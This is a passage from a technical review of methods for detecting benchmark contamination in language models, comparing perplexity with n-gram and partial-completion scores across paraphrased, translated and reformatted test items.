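Wei and colleagues found the same tendency with planted passages, biographies and test items. A given number of copies had a weaker effect on a model trained on 500 billion tokens than on one trained on 100 billion, and models could forget texts that appeared only early in training. A model with a long training run may therefore have low contamination scores even though the test was in its data.

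None of these experiments on forgetting tracked both 5-gram accuracy and perplexity. Bordt and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions by the probability of each option, so both of their measures depend on probabilities. Exact matches may well decline sooner than perplexity changes, if small drops in a token's probability are enough to make another token more likely. But a token can also lose probability and remain the most likely one for a long time, in which case perplexity would change first. Recording both scores during the same training run would show which changes first.

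### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The effect of training on test data can seem to fade, then return when developers prepare the model for use. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four existing models, with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, on a further 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion tokens and trained a clean version of each model for comparison. The contaminated models' accuracy rose sharply at first, then fell back to about the level of the clean ones.

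They then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' training splits, which contained no test items. The two methods were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it writes itself. The contaminated models now led by more than 2 percentage points in almost every comparison, and by at most 4.

These leads are small relative to the margin of error on tests this size. The formula Kocyigit and Yildirim use for their error bars gives a 95% margin of about ±3.8 points for the difference between two accuracies near 50% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The true margin is probably narrower because both models answered the same problems, but the recurrence of the pattern across models is still stronger evidence than any single lead. Kocyigit and Yildirim did not repeat the training with different seeds.

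After fine-tuning, the lead appeared only on the contaminated benchmarks, as expected if the models were recalling particular items. After reinforcement learning, a smaller lead also appeared on HumanEval and on GSMPlus, a set of edited GSM8K problems. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models had learned something more general from the leaked items. The HumanEval result is better evidence for this than the GSMPlus result, because a model that remembered an original GSM8K problem might have an advantage on its edited version.

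Fine-tuning can also weaken the signal of contamination in a model's probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on the MATH training set and measured the loss on the test set. The loss fell for models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, hardly changed at ten copies, and rose with more. On altered problems that none of the models had encountered in training, fine-tuning reduced the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models were thus improving at the task while their memorization of the test weakened. Perplexity on the test set combines these two changes, so it can stay the same while both occur.

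The two fine-tuning results are compatible. Kocyigit and Yildirim used five copies, within the range where fine-tuning lowered the loss, and compared contaminated models with clean ones. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier state. A contaminated model can lose some of what it memorized and still do better than a clean one.

Reinforcement learning can make contamination even harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on leaked items weakened every detection method in the study. Test questions can also leak into the reinforcement learning itself. To create known cases of this, *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) mixes half of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics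 competition, into a larger training set. The rewards depend on answers that the model wrote, so training need not make the wording of the reference solution more probable. Perplexity and n-gram accuracy could therefore both stay ordinary even though the model was trained on test questions.

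## Experiments that train on reworded, reformatted or translated copies

Benchmark items that reach a training corpus through web pages or instruction data have often been altered. If Xu and colleagues are right, perplexity still detects altered copies that n-gram accuracy misses. Few researchers have trained a model on altered copies and scored it on the original wording, and hardly any computed both scores, so much of the evidence comes from similar metrics.

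### What each alteration should do to the scores

The table compares a model trained only on altered copies with one that saw no copy at all.

| Change to the copy | What stays the same | 5-gram accuracy on the original | Perplexity on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout or delimiters | All the wording, in order | Much higher, except in runs that include a delimiter | Much lower, apart from a few costly tokens |
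| Reworded sentences | Names, numbers, some phrases | Slightly higher | Lower or higher |
| Translation | Numbers, formulas, some names | About the same, or lower | About the same, or higher |
| New question type | Usually the question | Higher in the question only | About the same if the score covers only the answer |

Training on a reworded copy can raise or lower a model's perplexity on the original, because the model also learns the new words. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) paraphrases a GSM8K problem that begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", replacing "lay" with "produce" and "per" with "each". The next table gives invented probabilities for the tokens that follow "Janet's ducks" in the original.

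| Token in the original | No exposure | A few copies of the paraphrase | Many copies of the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| lay | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| eggs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| per | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| day | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Perplexity | 3.12 | 2.08 | 4.93 |

A few copies lower the perplexity because the model assigns a higher probability to the number 16. With many copies, it assigns such high probabilities to "produce" and "each" that the original wording has a higher perplexity than it would under a model with no exposure. The 5-gram fails in all three cases. Xu and colleagues' claim therefore holds in the middle column, but in the last column perplexity ranks the exposed model as less contaminated than the unexposed one.

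### New layouts and small edits

The most precise measurements come from Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They generated passages of 100 tokens and trained existing models further on data that included altered copies of them. They then measured how well the models' token probabilities separated these passages from similar ones left out of the training data, and calculated how many exact copies would have given the same separation. The result is expressed per altered copy, so a value of 0.6 means that ten altered copies have the effect of six exact ones.

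| Alteration | Value of one altered copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between stretches of 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between stretches of 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Stretches shuffled so that 10% of token pairs change order | about 0.53 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |

The insertions are the closest equivalent to new delimiters, and they had little effect. When the 20-token stretches were instead scattered through the training data, the value was only 0.48, so the models evidently learned connections across the inserted noise. Real delimiters should have even less effect, since they repeat from item to item and a model can learn to expect them.

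Each set of altered copies also included the original passage once, so these values measure how much altered copies add to the effect of one exact copy. Altered copies alone might have a weaker effect.

Shilov and colleagues also checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the passages approximately. Altered copies contributed about as much to approximate reproduction as to the signal in the probabilities. This is the closest anyone has come to comparing the two kinds of score on altered text, and it does not support a large advantage for perplexity. Approximate reproduction is easier than an exact match, but reformatting leaves long stretches of wording intact that can still match exactly. If ChatGLM2-6B did learn from a reformatted GSM8K, as Xu and colleagues suspect, its n-gram accuracy should have risen along with its perplexity score.

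In an earlier experiment, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted ten versions of each passage in public-domain books. The reported probability that a planted passage looks more familiar to the model than one left out was 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.87 with four tokens replaced, 0.68 with 32 replaced and 0.59 for a single copy.

Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues searched part of SlimPajama, a web corpus whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They estimate that a passage with 1,000 exact copies there has about 4,000 more copies that differ by at most 14 edits. Some come from Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow the same template. Counting only exact copies can therefore greatly understate how often a model was trained on a text or a close variant of it.

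Near-copies in the training data affect perplexity. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured each model's perplexity on monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles to find the month with the lowest perplexity. One model was trained only on the RefinedWeb corpus, which excludes Wikipedia's own site, but its perplexity was still lowest on versions from around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles. The RedPajama models' training data included a Wikipedia download from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, because more than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the data was older than 2023. Some of the duplicates differed only in spacing or citation numbers.

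If several versions of a benchmark are in circulation, perplexity may be lowest on the version with the most copies, even if that is not the official one. Cheng and colleagues counted a document as a copy only if it was within about 20% of some version by edit distance, so their results provide little evidence about thorough rewording. They also did not measure exact matches.

### Reworded sentences

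Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on reworded copies of a benchmark can raise a model's accuracy on it almost as much as training on exact copies. They had a strong language model reword three test sets, then trained Llama 2 and its programming version, CodeLlama, on the reworded copies. For MMLU, they made 16 passes through the data. The table shows percent accuracy on the original tests.

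| Model and benchmark | Before | Trained on the test itself | Trained on the reworded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 45.3 | 100 | 82.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 54.8 | 100 | 85.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 14.6 | 100 | 86.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 28.7 | 100 | 95.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 100 | 67.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B, HumanEval | 36.0 | 100 | 81.1 |

Yang and colleagues also tested whether filters could find the reworded items. A filter that looks for ten consecutive matching words or tokens had F1 scores of 0.82 to 1 on exact copies from three MMLU subjects, but zero on paraphrases and Chinese translations. It scored zero on paraphrases partly because the researchers had rejected rewordings that overlap detection still caught. A slower method, in which GPT-4 compares each test item with the most similar training items, had F1 scores of at least 0.94.

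They used that method to find reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model. They also found that 79 of the 5,000 MATH test problems (1.6%) have a reworded counterpart in MATH's own training split. Subtracting one split's relative drop from the other's therefore removes a little real exposure, but too little to affect a ranking much. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool that tolerates differences in wording, flagged 36 items across seven benchmarks that exact search had not flagged.

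Later studies also found gains in accuracy. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded duplicates from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and raised accuracy on it by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports inflated scores even for models trained on the paraphrases that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original.

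None of these gains shows how n-gram accuracy or perplexity changes. Yang and colleagues expected that a model trained on varied test items would not complete the original prompt, but they reported no experiment to test this. The best available figures again come from the 2026 mosaic-memory experiments, in which three language models paraphrased the planted passages.

| Paraphrasing model | Four-token runs shared with the original, out of 97 | Value of one paraphrase |
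|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |

Paraphrasing removed between two thirds and seven eighths of an exact copy's effect on the probabilities. The remaining effect was larger when the paraphrase shared more short runs of text with the original, which an exact-match score could also pick up. Meaning mattered less than this overlap. Replacing 15 of the 100 tokens at random, which garbles the passage, left a value of 0.43, higher than for any of the paraphrases. When the replacements made sense in context, the value was 0.52. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might retain more of the meaning.

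Other work also finds that probabilities lose much of their signal after rewording. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found that tests of whether a text was in the training data weakened sharply when the training text had been reworded, although some signal remained under certain kinds of fine-tuning. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes likelihood and text completion as useful when the wording overlaps but fragile otherwise.

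One result seems to contradict this. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found little or no decline when it paraphrased the text being tested but not the training text. But in its test set, WikiMIA, older Wikipedia articles count as seen and newer ones as unseen. Paraphrasing an article does not change its subject or date, so the method may have been detecting those.

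How well perplexity detects reworded test items therefore depends on how much the wording has changed. A light paraphrase keeps many short word sequences from the original and leaves traces in both perplexity and exact-match scores. Training on a thorough paraphrase can still raise the model's accuracy, even when most of the signal is gone from both scores.

### Translation

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) measured n-gram accuracy after training on translations. They translated three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MathQA (mathematics problems), into seven languages. They then trained two models on one benchmark in one language at a time, with 36 passes through the data, and tested them in English.

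Accuracy on MathQA rose from 42% to between 82% and 95% for LLaMA3-8B, and from 39% to between 77% and 90% for Qwen1.5-7B. On MMLU it rose by 1 to 17 percentage points, usually more for European languages than for Asian ones. The results on ARC-Challenge were erratic, and five of the seven translations lowered Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy. Yao and colleagues suspect that the translations, which they made with LLaMA3-8B, were poor.

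N-gram accuracy on the English text changed in the opposite direction:

| Model and benchmark | No added exposure | Exact copy | Translated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 10.02% | 73.34% | 2.32% to 4.83% |
| LLaMA3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 4.91% | 70.66% | 2.94% to 5.32% |
| LLaMA3-8B, MathQA | 8.40% | 45.11% | 5.15% to 8.09% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MMLU | 8.78% | 70.56% | 2.51% to 5.35% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 22.25% | 33.33% | 0.19% to 1.08% |
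| Qwen1.5-7B, MathQA | 20.98% | 44.31% | 7.05% to 11.97% |

In 41 of the 42 cases, the model trained on a translation matched less English text than the model without added exposure. This happened even on MathQA, where most of the answer options are numbers. Long training in another language may have changed how the models continue English text. The drop would be suspicious if an evaluator had the earlier model for comparison, but for a released model the score would simply look low. (The exact-copy figures are closer to the maximum than they appear. In the procedure as printed, the last of the five starting points falls at the end of the text, where nothing is left to match, so no model can score above 80%.)

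The same study included a test based on probabilities, but it doesn't settle whether perplexity can still detect contamination when the copies are translated. The test compares the probability of a benchmark's items in their published order with their probability when shuffled. A model that learned the benchmark as one file should assign the published order a higher probability. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that this test cannot detect paraphrased copies, copies in another layout or items that appeared one at a time in the training data. In the study, the test detected only one of the 42 translated cases at the usual 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about two. But it missed four of the six exact copies too, so its failure on the translated cases is weak evidence that translation hides contamination from perplexity.

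Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, used a score closer to perplexity. They fine-tuned four models on English training data plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of MMLU's evaluation questions in Arabic. Accuracy on the English questions rose with each step for all four:

| Model | No Arabic questions | All Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
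| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

(Gemma's gain is hard to interpret, because guessing among four options would give 25%.)

The likelihood test Min-K%++ flags text to which a model gives unusually high token probabilities. It should rank exposed questions above unexposed ones more than half the time, but on MMLU it did so only 33% to 44% of the time. For Llama and Mistral, the rate was lower after training on all the Arabic questions than after training on 10% of them. Min-K%++ is not the same measure as perplexity, but this result makes it doubtful that perplexity on the English wording would have revealed the exposure.

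One sign of contamination did survive translation in Llama, which appeared to remember the original order of the answer options. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled the options, hid a wrong one and asked for the missing text, Llama answered with the hidden option's original letter in 64.5% of cases at 50% exposure, compared with 25% by chance. The other models showed no consistent effect. Accuracy gains were also inconsistent on XQuAD, where remembering the questions helps less because the benchmark supplies a passage containing the answer.

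### A changed question type

Changing the question type could reverse the pattern that Xu and colleagues expect. Suppose a developer trains a model on a fill-in-the-blank question with its correct word, and an evaluator tests the model on the same question as multiple choice. N-gram accuracy would detect the exposure because the question's sentence is unchanged. Perplexity would not, because it is measured only on the answer, which is now in an unfamiliar format.

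No published experiment has compared both scores on models trained on altered copies. CodeReviewQA's multiple-choice version doesn't provide that comparison, since nobody knows whether the models were trained on the original. Wei and colleagues have released models that would allow a proper test. They planted items from Winogrande, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences, in training data as completed sentences and as multiple-choice questions. They also trained a separate set of models on paraphrases of their planted texts, so an evaluator could compare the two scores under both reformatting and paraphrasing.

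Differences between training and testing formats affect accuracy. Hidayat and colleagues found that models often gave wrong answers to questions whose option text they could reproduce. On the MMLU questions that their n-gram test flagged, Llama-3.1-8B answered 51% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B 64%. The researchers suggest that training a model to continue a text does not teach it to choose among options by comparing their probabilities.

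New multiple-choice options can also raise n-gram accuracy when the model has never seen the benchmark. Every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject uses the same options, such as "Wrong, Not Wrong", and Hidayat and colleagues found many false alarms in that subject. An evaluator who converts a benchmark to multiple choice should leave stock options like these out of the score.

### When the paraphrased reference set has leaked

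If a model trained on paraphrases, a paraphrased reference set can no longer stand in for unseen text. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, show the effect on accuracy, using published results from versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained on known test items. They calculated how much more accurate each model was on the originals than on the paraphrases, then subtracted the same difference for the base model without that training. The result averaged 18.7 percentage points for models trained on the original test and −9.1 for models trained on the paraphrased test. Their contamination test flagged 75% of the models trained on the original test and none of those trained on the paraphrased test.

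Testing on newly written questions of the same kind solved the problem. Models trained on the paraphrases scored 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases than on the new questions, again relative to the base model. The comparison with the base model is needed because rewording can change a question's difficulty. Paraphrasing made the HellaSwag questions harder, so even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the originals.

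Xiao and Cheng measured correct answers, but the relative drops in n-gram accuracy and perplexity depend on the same comparison. Invented scores show the result:

| Text in the training data | 5-gram accuracy, original / paraphrase | Relative drop | Perplexity, original / paraphrase | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16% / 16% | 0% | 3.3 / 3.3 | 0% |
| Original only | 48% / 30% | 37.5% | 1.4 / 2.1 | 50% |
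| Paraphrase only | 30% / 48% | −60% | 2.1 / 1.4 | −33% |
| Both | 48% / 48% | 0% | 1.4 / 1.4 | 0% |

A model trained on both versions has the same relative drops as one trained on neither, although its raw scores are far better. If a model is trained on the paraphrase alone, both drops are negative. In practice the effect should be smaller, because the evaluator's paraphrases would rarely match those in the training data. They could still share many phrases, particularly if the same language model wrote both.

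The train-test difference can then point to the wrong split. Suppose a developer trained on paraphrases of the training split but nothing from the test split. If we ignore any spillover to the test split, the table's figures give a relative drop in 5-gram accuracy of −60% on the training split and 0% on the test split. The difference is −60 points, which an evaluator would normally take as a sign that the test split had leaked. Checking the raw scores helps because both versions of the training split would have unusually high n-gram accuracy and low perplexity compared with the test split.

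## Tests on text the model cannot have seen

Raw scores like these are easier to judge against an unseen control, which is text published after a model's training ended. The model may be able to predict this text but cannot recall it, so anything a contamination test flags there is a false alarm. The share of control items flagged estimates how often the test would flag items in a clean benchmark.

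False alarms occur because a model can sometimes predict text it has never seen. A geometry question that introduces triangle ABC and gives the lengths of its sides may well end by asking for "the area of triangle ABC". A capable model can produce those words by greedy decoding, which counts as a match. It also gives them high probabilities, which lowers perplexity.

### Completing a question from its first part

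Reinforcement learning with random or even wrong rewards had raised the scores of Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, but had done little for Llama models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen models had already seen the problems. To check, they used partial-prompt completion, giving a model the first part of a question and testing whether greedy decoding produced the rest. They used later questions as a control.

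One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question correctly, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question. The table shows how often two models exactly reproduced the rest of a question after receiving 40%, 60% or 80% of its text.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 40% | 60% | 80% | Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 60% | 80% |
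|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |

Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 questions and none of the later ones. The later sets are small, with 30 problems in AIME 2025 and the 100 that Wu and colleagues used from LiveMathBench. Zero matches in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, and zero in 100 with up to about 4%, but both limits are far below 54.6%. Llama-3.1-8B completed only 3.8% of the same MATH-500 questions, which helps rule out the explanation that they are simply easier to complete.

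Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of the question, compared with 2% of LiveMathBench problems. A model can seldom work out the answer to a question whose ending is missing, so this is further evidence that it had learned the MATH-500 problems together with their answers.

Partial-prompt completion is similar to n-gram accuracy but stricter. It uses one starting point per item, and the model must reproduce everything that follows, not just the next five or ten tokens. It also covers only the question, which the perplexity score of Xu and colleagues leaves out.

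### How many words are left

The 80% columns contain matches on AIME 2025 questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B cannot have seen. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measures how common such false alarms are and what causes them. It tests seven models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the MATH-500 benchmark, using the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026 as controls. It flags a continuation if its ROUGE-L similarity to the real ending is at least 0.75, and it reports exact matches separately.

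Flags on MATH-500 depend heavily on how much of the question remains. These are the shares flagged after a 60% cut:

| Words left | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| 9 to 14 | 162 | 22.8% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| 15 to 24 | 105 | 16.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

The share of problems flagged would fall somewhat as endings get longer even if every flag came from recall. A model that recalls each word with 98% probability reproduces eight words 85% of the time and 25 words 60% of the time. The decline in the table is much steeper, which suggests that many short endings are predictable. The last row is uncertain because 5.5% of 55 problems is only three.

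The effect also distorts comparisons between benchmarks. A 60% cut leaves a median of 22 words per problem in MinervaMath, an older set, compared with 11 in MATH-500. The seven models had flag rates of only 0.4% to 3.3% on MinervaMath. A benchmark may therefore have a low completion rate because its questions are long.

On the controls, exact match produced no false positives at 40% or 60%, but at 80% it flagged 8.6% of the 420 model-problem combinations. ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% at 60% and 13.1% at 80%. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete when the model is given the first 80% of the problem. Wu and colleagues' 60% result therefore holds up under this check, but their 80% figures include some matches not caused by exposure.

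Three of the seven models could have seen AIME 2025, and similar versions of several of its problems were online before the contest. Anand therefore also gives results for AIME 2026 alone, which is later than all seven models. Exact match still flagged 6.2% at the 80% cut and nothing at the shorter cuts.

Sixty problems are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate for a single model, since zero flags out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. Pooling the seven models lowers that limit to less than 1%, but only if their results are independent. They may not be, because an ending that one model can easily guess is likely to be easy for the others. AIME problems also tend to be longer than MATH problems, so a 60% cut probably leaves more text to reproduce in AIME problems, and the false-alarm rate could be higher on MATH-500 than on these controls.

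### Comparing model families on the same questions

Stock phrases could explain the short matches. "Express your answer as a common fraction", a frequent ending in MATH, occurs 6,519 times in the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To test this, Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. If stock phrases were responsible, a continuation should resemble those endings too. Anand had predicted that stock phrases would account for at least 30% of the flags, but they accounted for 21%. Most of the predictability comes from the individual question, for example when its last words repeat a quantity defined earlier in the question.

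Other models' attempts at the same question are a better control for this. Anand calls a flag "specific" if the model's ROUGE-L score is at least 0.75 and the median score for models from other families is below 0.5.

| Model | All flags, 60% shown | Specific flags, 40% shown | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6% | 9.8% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 14.6% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
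| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8.0% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of all flags rises from 13.0% at a 40% cut to 35.8% at an 80% cut, while the share of specific flags hardly changes. That stability is good evidence that the specific flags measure something other than short endings.

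The comparison also removes real recall that several model families share. If every model had memorised a famous problem, none would get a specific flag for it. Four of the five models compared with Qwen2.5 are later Qwen models or descendants of Qwen2.5-Math, so the 11.4% may well be an underestimate.

### Recall that later training removes

Those descendants are the R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the smaller Qwen2.5-Math models on solutions written by its larger model R1, a form of distillation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly in Wu and colleagues' test. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was fine-tuned from it, completed 2.6% with the problems cut at the same point.

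Ordinary instruction tuning seems to have a weaker effect in the same direction. Wu and colleagues report 21.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and Anand reports 8.8% for the instruction-tuned version, although the two studies cut and score the text slightly differently. This agrees with the experiments with planted leaks in which later training weakened the traces of the leak.

A distilled model could lose the wording of a benchmark and keep an advantage on it. Anand treats the result as consistent with missed contamination but not as proof, because the study did not measure whether the distilled models still had such an advantage. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that students memorised 2.1 to 2.4 times less than models fine-tuned on the same text without a teacher. This finding supports the explanation only indirectly, because it concerns text used during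 distillation, whereas the R1-Distill models' base had learned MATH problems beforehand.

Olmo 3 gives another reason not to trust a clean result. Its developers removed benchmark matches from the later stages of training but not from the first. Anand searched public web data for a 15-word stretch from the middle of each MATH-500 problem. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was flagged on only one of the 28 problems found in that data, compared with 16 of the 163 found neither there nor in OLMo 2's corpus. The flags do not track exposure, though 28 problems is a small sample and the web data was a substitute for Olmo 3's own corpus.

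Anand did not compute perplexity, so it remains unknown whether the R1-Distill models still give MATH text unusually high probabilities after losing the ability to complete it.

### False alarms in perplexity

A model can score zero on a completion test of unseen text, but its perplexity on any text has some value. Unseen control text is therefore needed to establish which perplexity values are normal, so its similarity to the benchmark matters even more than in a completion test.

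Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested how well a model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, separates training text from unseen text. They used models trained on the Pile, a large public text collection with a held-out test set. Their measure is the chance that a random training text has a lower loss than a random unseen one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

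| Unseen text, 12-billion-parameter model | Chance that training text looks more familiar |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, from the same period | 51.6% |
| Wikipedia, same period, little shared wording | 66.6% |
| Wikipedia, articles from August 2023 onwards | 68.0% |
| Medical papers, from the same period | 50.6% |
| Medical papers, same period, little shared wording | 78.0% |

The model is the same in every row. Replacing the unseen Wikipedia articles with later ones raised the result from 51.6% to 68.0%, so nearly all of the apparent success came from changing the control articles. Later articles contain new names and events, and fewer of their seven-word runs also occur in the training data. Duan and colleagues got a similar increase without changing the date, by keeping only unseen passages that shared at most 20% of their seven-word runs with the training data.

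Even a model that never trained on the benchmark may have lower perplexity on benchmark questions from 2021 than on control questions from 2026, because its training data contains more writing like the older questions.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how well detection can work using only differences in the text. They built classifiers that never query a language model and tried them on eight datasets made for testing detectors. On WikiMIA, where the "seen" articles are older than the "unseen" ones, a classifier that only counts words found 94.7% of the seen articles at a 5% false-alarm rate. The best published detector that queries a model had found 43.2%. A classifier that used only the dates mentioned in each article found 52.3%.

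The classifiers beat the best published result on all eight datasets, although the margin was tiny (2.7% against 2.5%) when the seen and unseen papers were only a month apart. These datasets therefore cannot show whether perplexity detects exposure. Evaluators can check their own controls by training a simple word classifier to tell the benchmark from the control. If it succeeds, a gap in perplexity may come from date or style.

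Reference text written by a language model has the same problem. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that two sets of unseen documents could differ enough in perplexity to cause significant false alarms, and proposed generating closely matched reference text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested that approach on benchmark-sized samples and found that a classifier could usually tell real from synthetic endings by the text alone. The test produced a p-value of 0.007 on Hacker News posts that one 1.4-billion-parameter model had not been trained on. Xu and colleagues' GPT-3.5 paraphrases carry the same risk.

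Averaging over a whole benchmark reduces noise but not the bias from a poorly matched control. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that detecting training data from a model's probabilities works on large language models only when the test pools many documents. Benchmark perplexity pools many items, but if the control is slightly harder to predict, adding more items only makes the misleading difference more statistically significant.

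Better detectors still struggle to tell whether a model has seen a single text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) uses a test that needs much more computation because it trains many reference models for comparison. The test did better than chance on models with up to 1 billion parameters, but stayed below 70% on the measure in the table under practical conditions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides seen and unseen texts matched for date, quality and vocabulary, along with a version that leaves these differences in. Running perplexity on both versions shows how much its success at separating seen from unseen texts depends on those differences.

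A second model can serve as a control for perplexity, as other families did for completion. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Perplexity, benchmark | Perplexity, later control | Gap in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| Model known to be clean | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.26 |

The suspect model has much lower perplexity on the benchmark than on the control text, but the clean model has the same gap. If the suspect's perplexity on the benchmark were 1.5, its gap would be 0.55 nats, and the 0.29 nats beyond the clean model's gap would need another explanation.

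The two models should have similar training cutoffs. When Duan and colleagues subtracted another model's loss, training text looked more familiar than later Wikipedia articles 79.6% of the time, up from 68.0% without the subtraction. This may be because the second model had trained on more recent text and so predicted the later articles relatively well.

### The probability of an exact continuation

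Some measures combine the two approaches by asking how probable an exact continuation is. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* starts from q, the chance of producing the whole continuation in one sampled attempt. The number of attempts n needed to produce it at least once with probability p is then

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For the passage that greedy decoding missed and sampling produced 16.2% of the time, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of success.

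The measure contains the same information as perplexity over the continuation. For k tokens, perplexity is q raised to the power −1/k, so a probability of 16.2% over 50 tokens corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.04. But q applies to one whole passage, while benchmark perplexity averages over many tokens and items. Neither measure shows whether the passage was probable because the model had seen it.

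Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, add a correction for common text. Write p for the prefix (the text shown to the model), s for the continuation, P(s|p) for the probability of s after p, and P(s) for its average probability after other prefixes. By Bayes' rule,

P(s|p) = P(s) × P(p|s) / P(p)

P(s|p) can therefore be high because s is common everywhere or because s is closely tied to this particular p. After "The murder was committed by", a model may continue with "John Doe" because it is a common placeholder name. Their test counts a passage as memorised only if it meets both conditions:

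P(s|p) > m, and P(s|p) / P(s) > n

Here n is a threshold, not a number of attempts. Tiwari and colleagues estimate P(s) by averaging the model's probability of s after each of 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. They set m at 0.01 for four-token continuations and 0.0001 for 50-token ones. They choose n separately for each model, using phrases known to be easy to predict.

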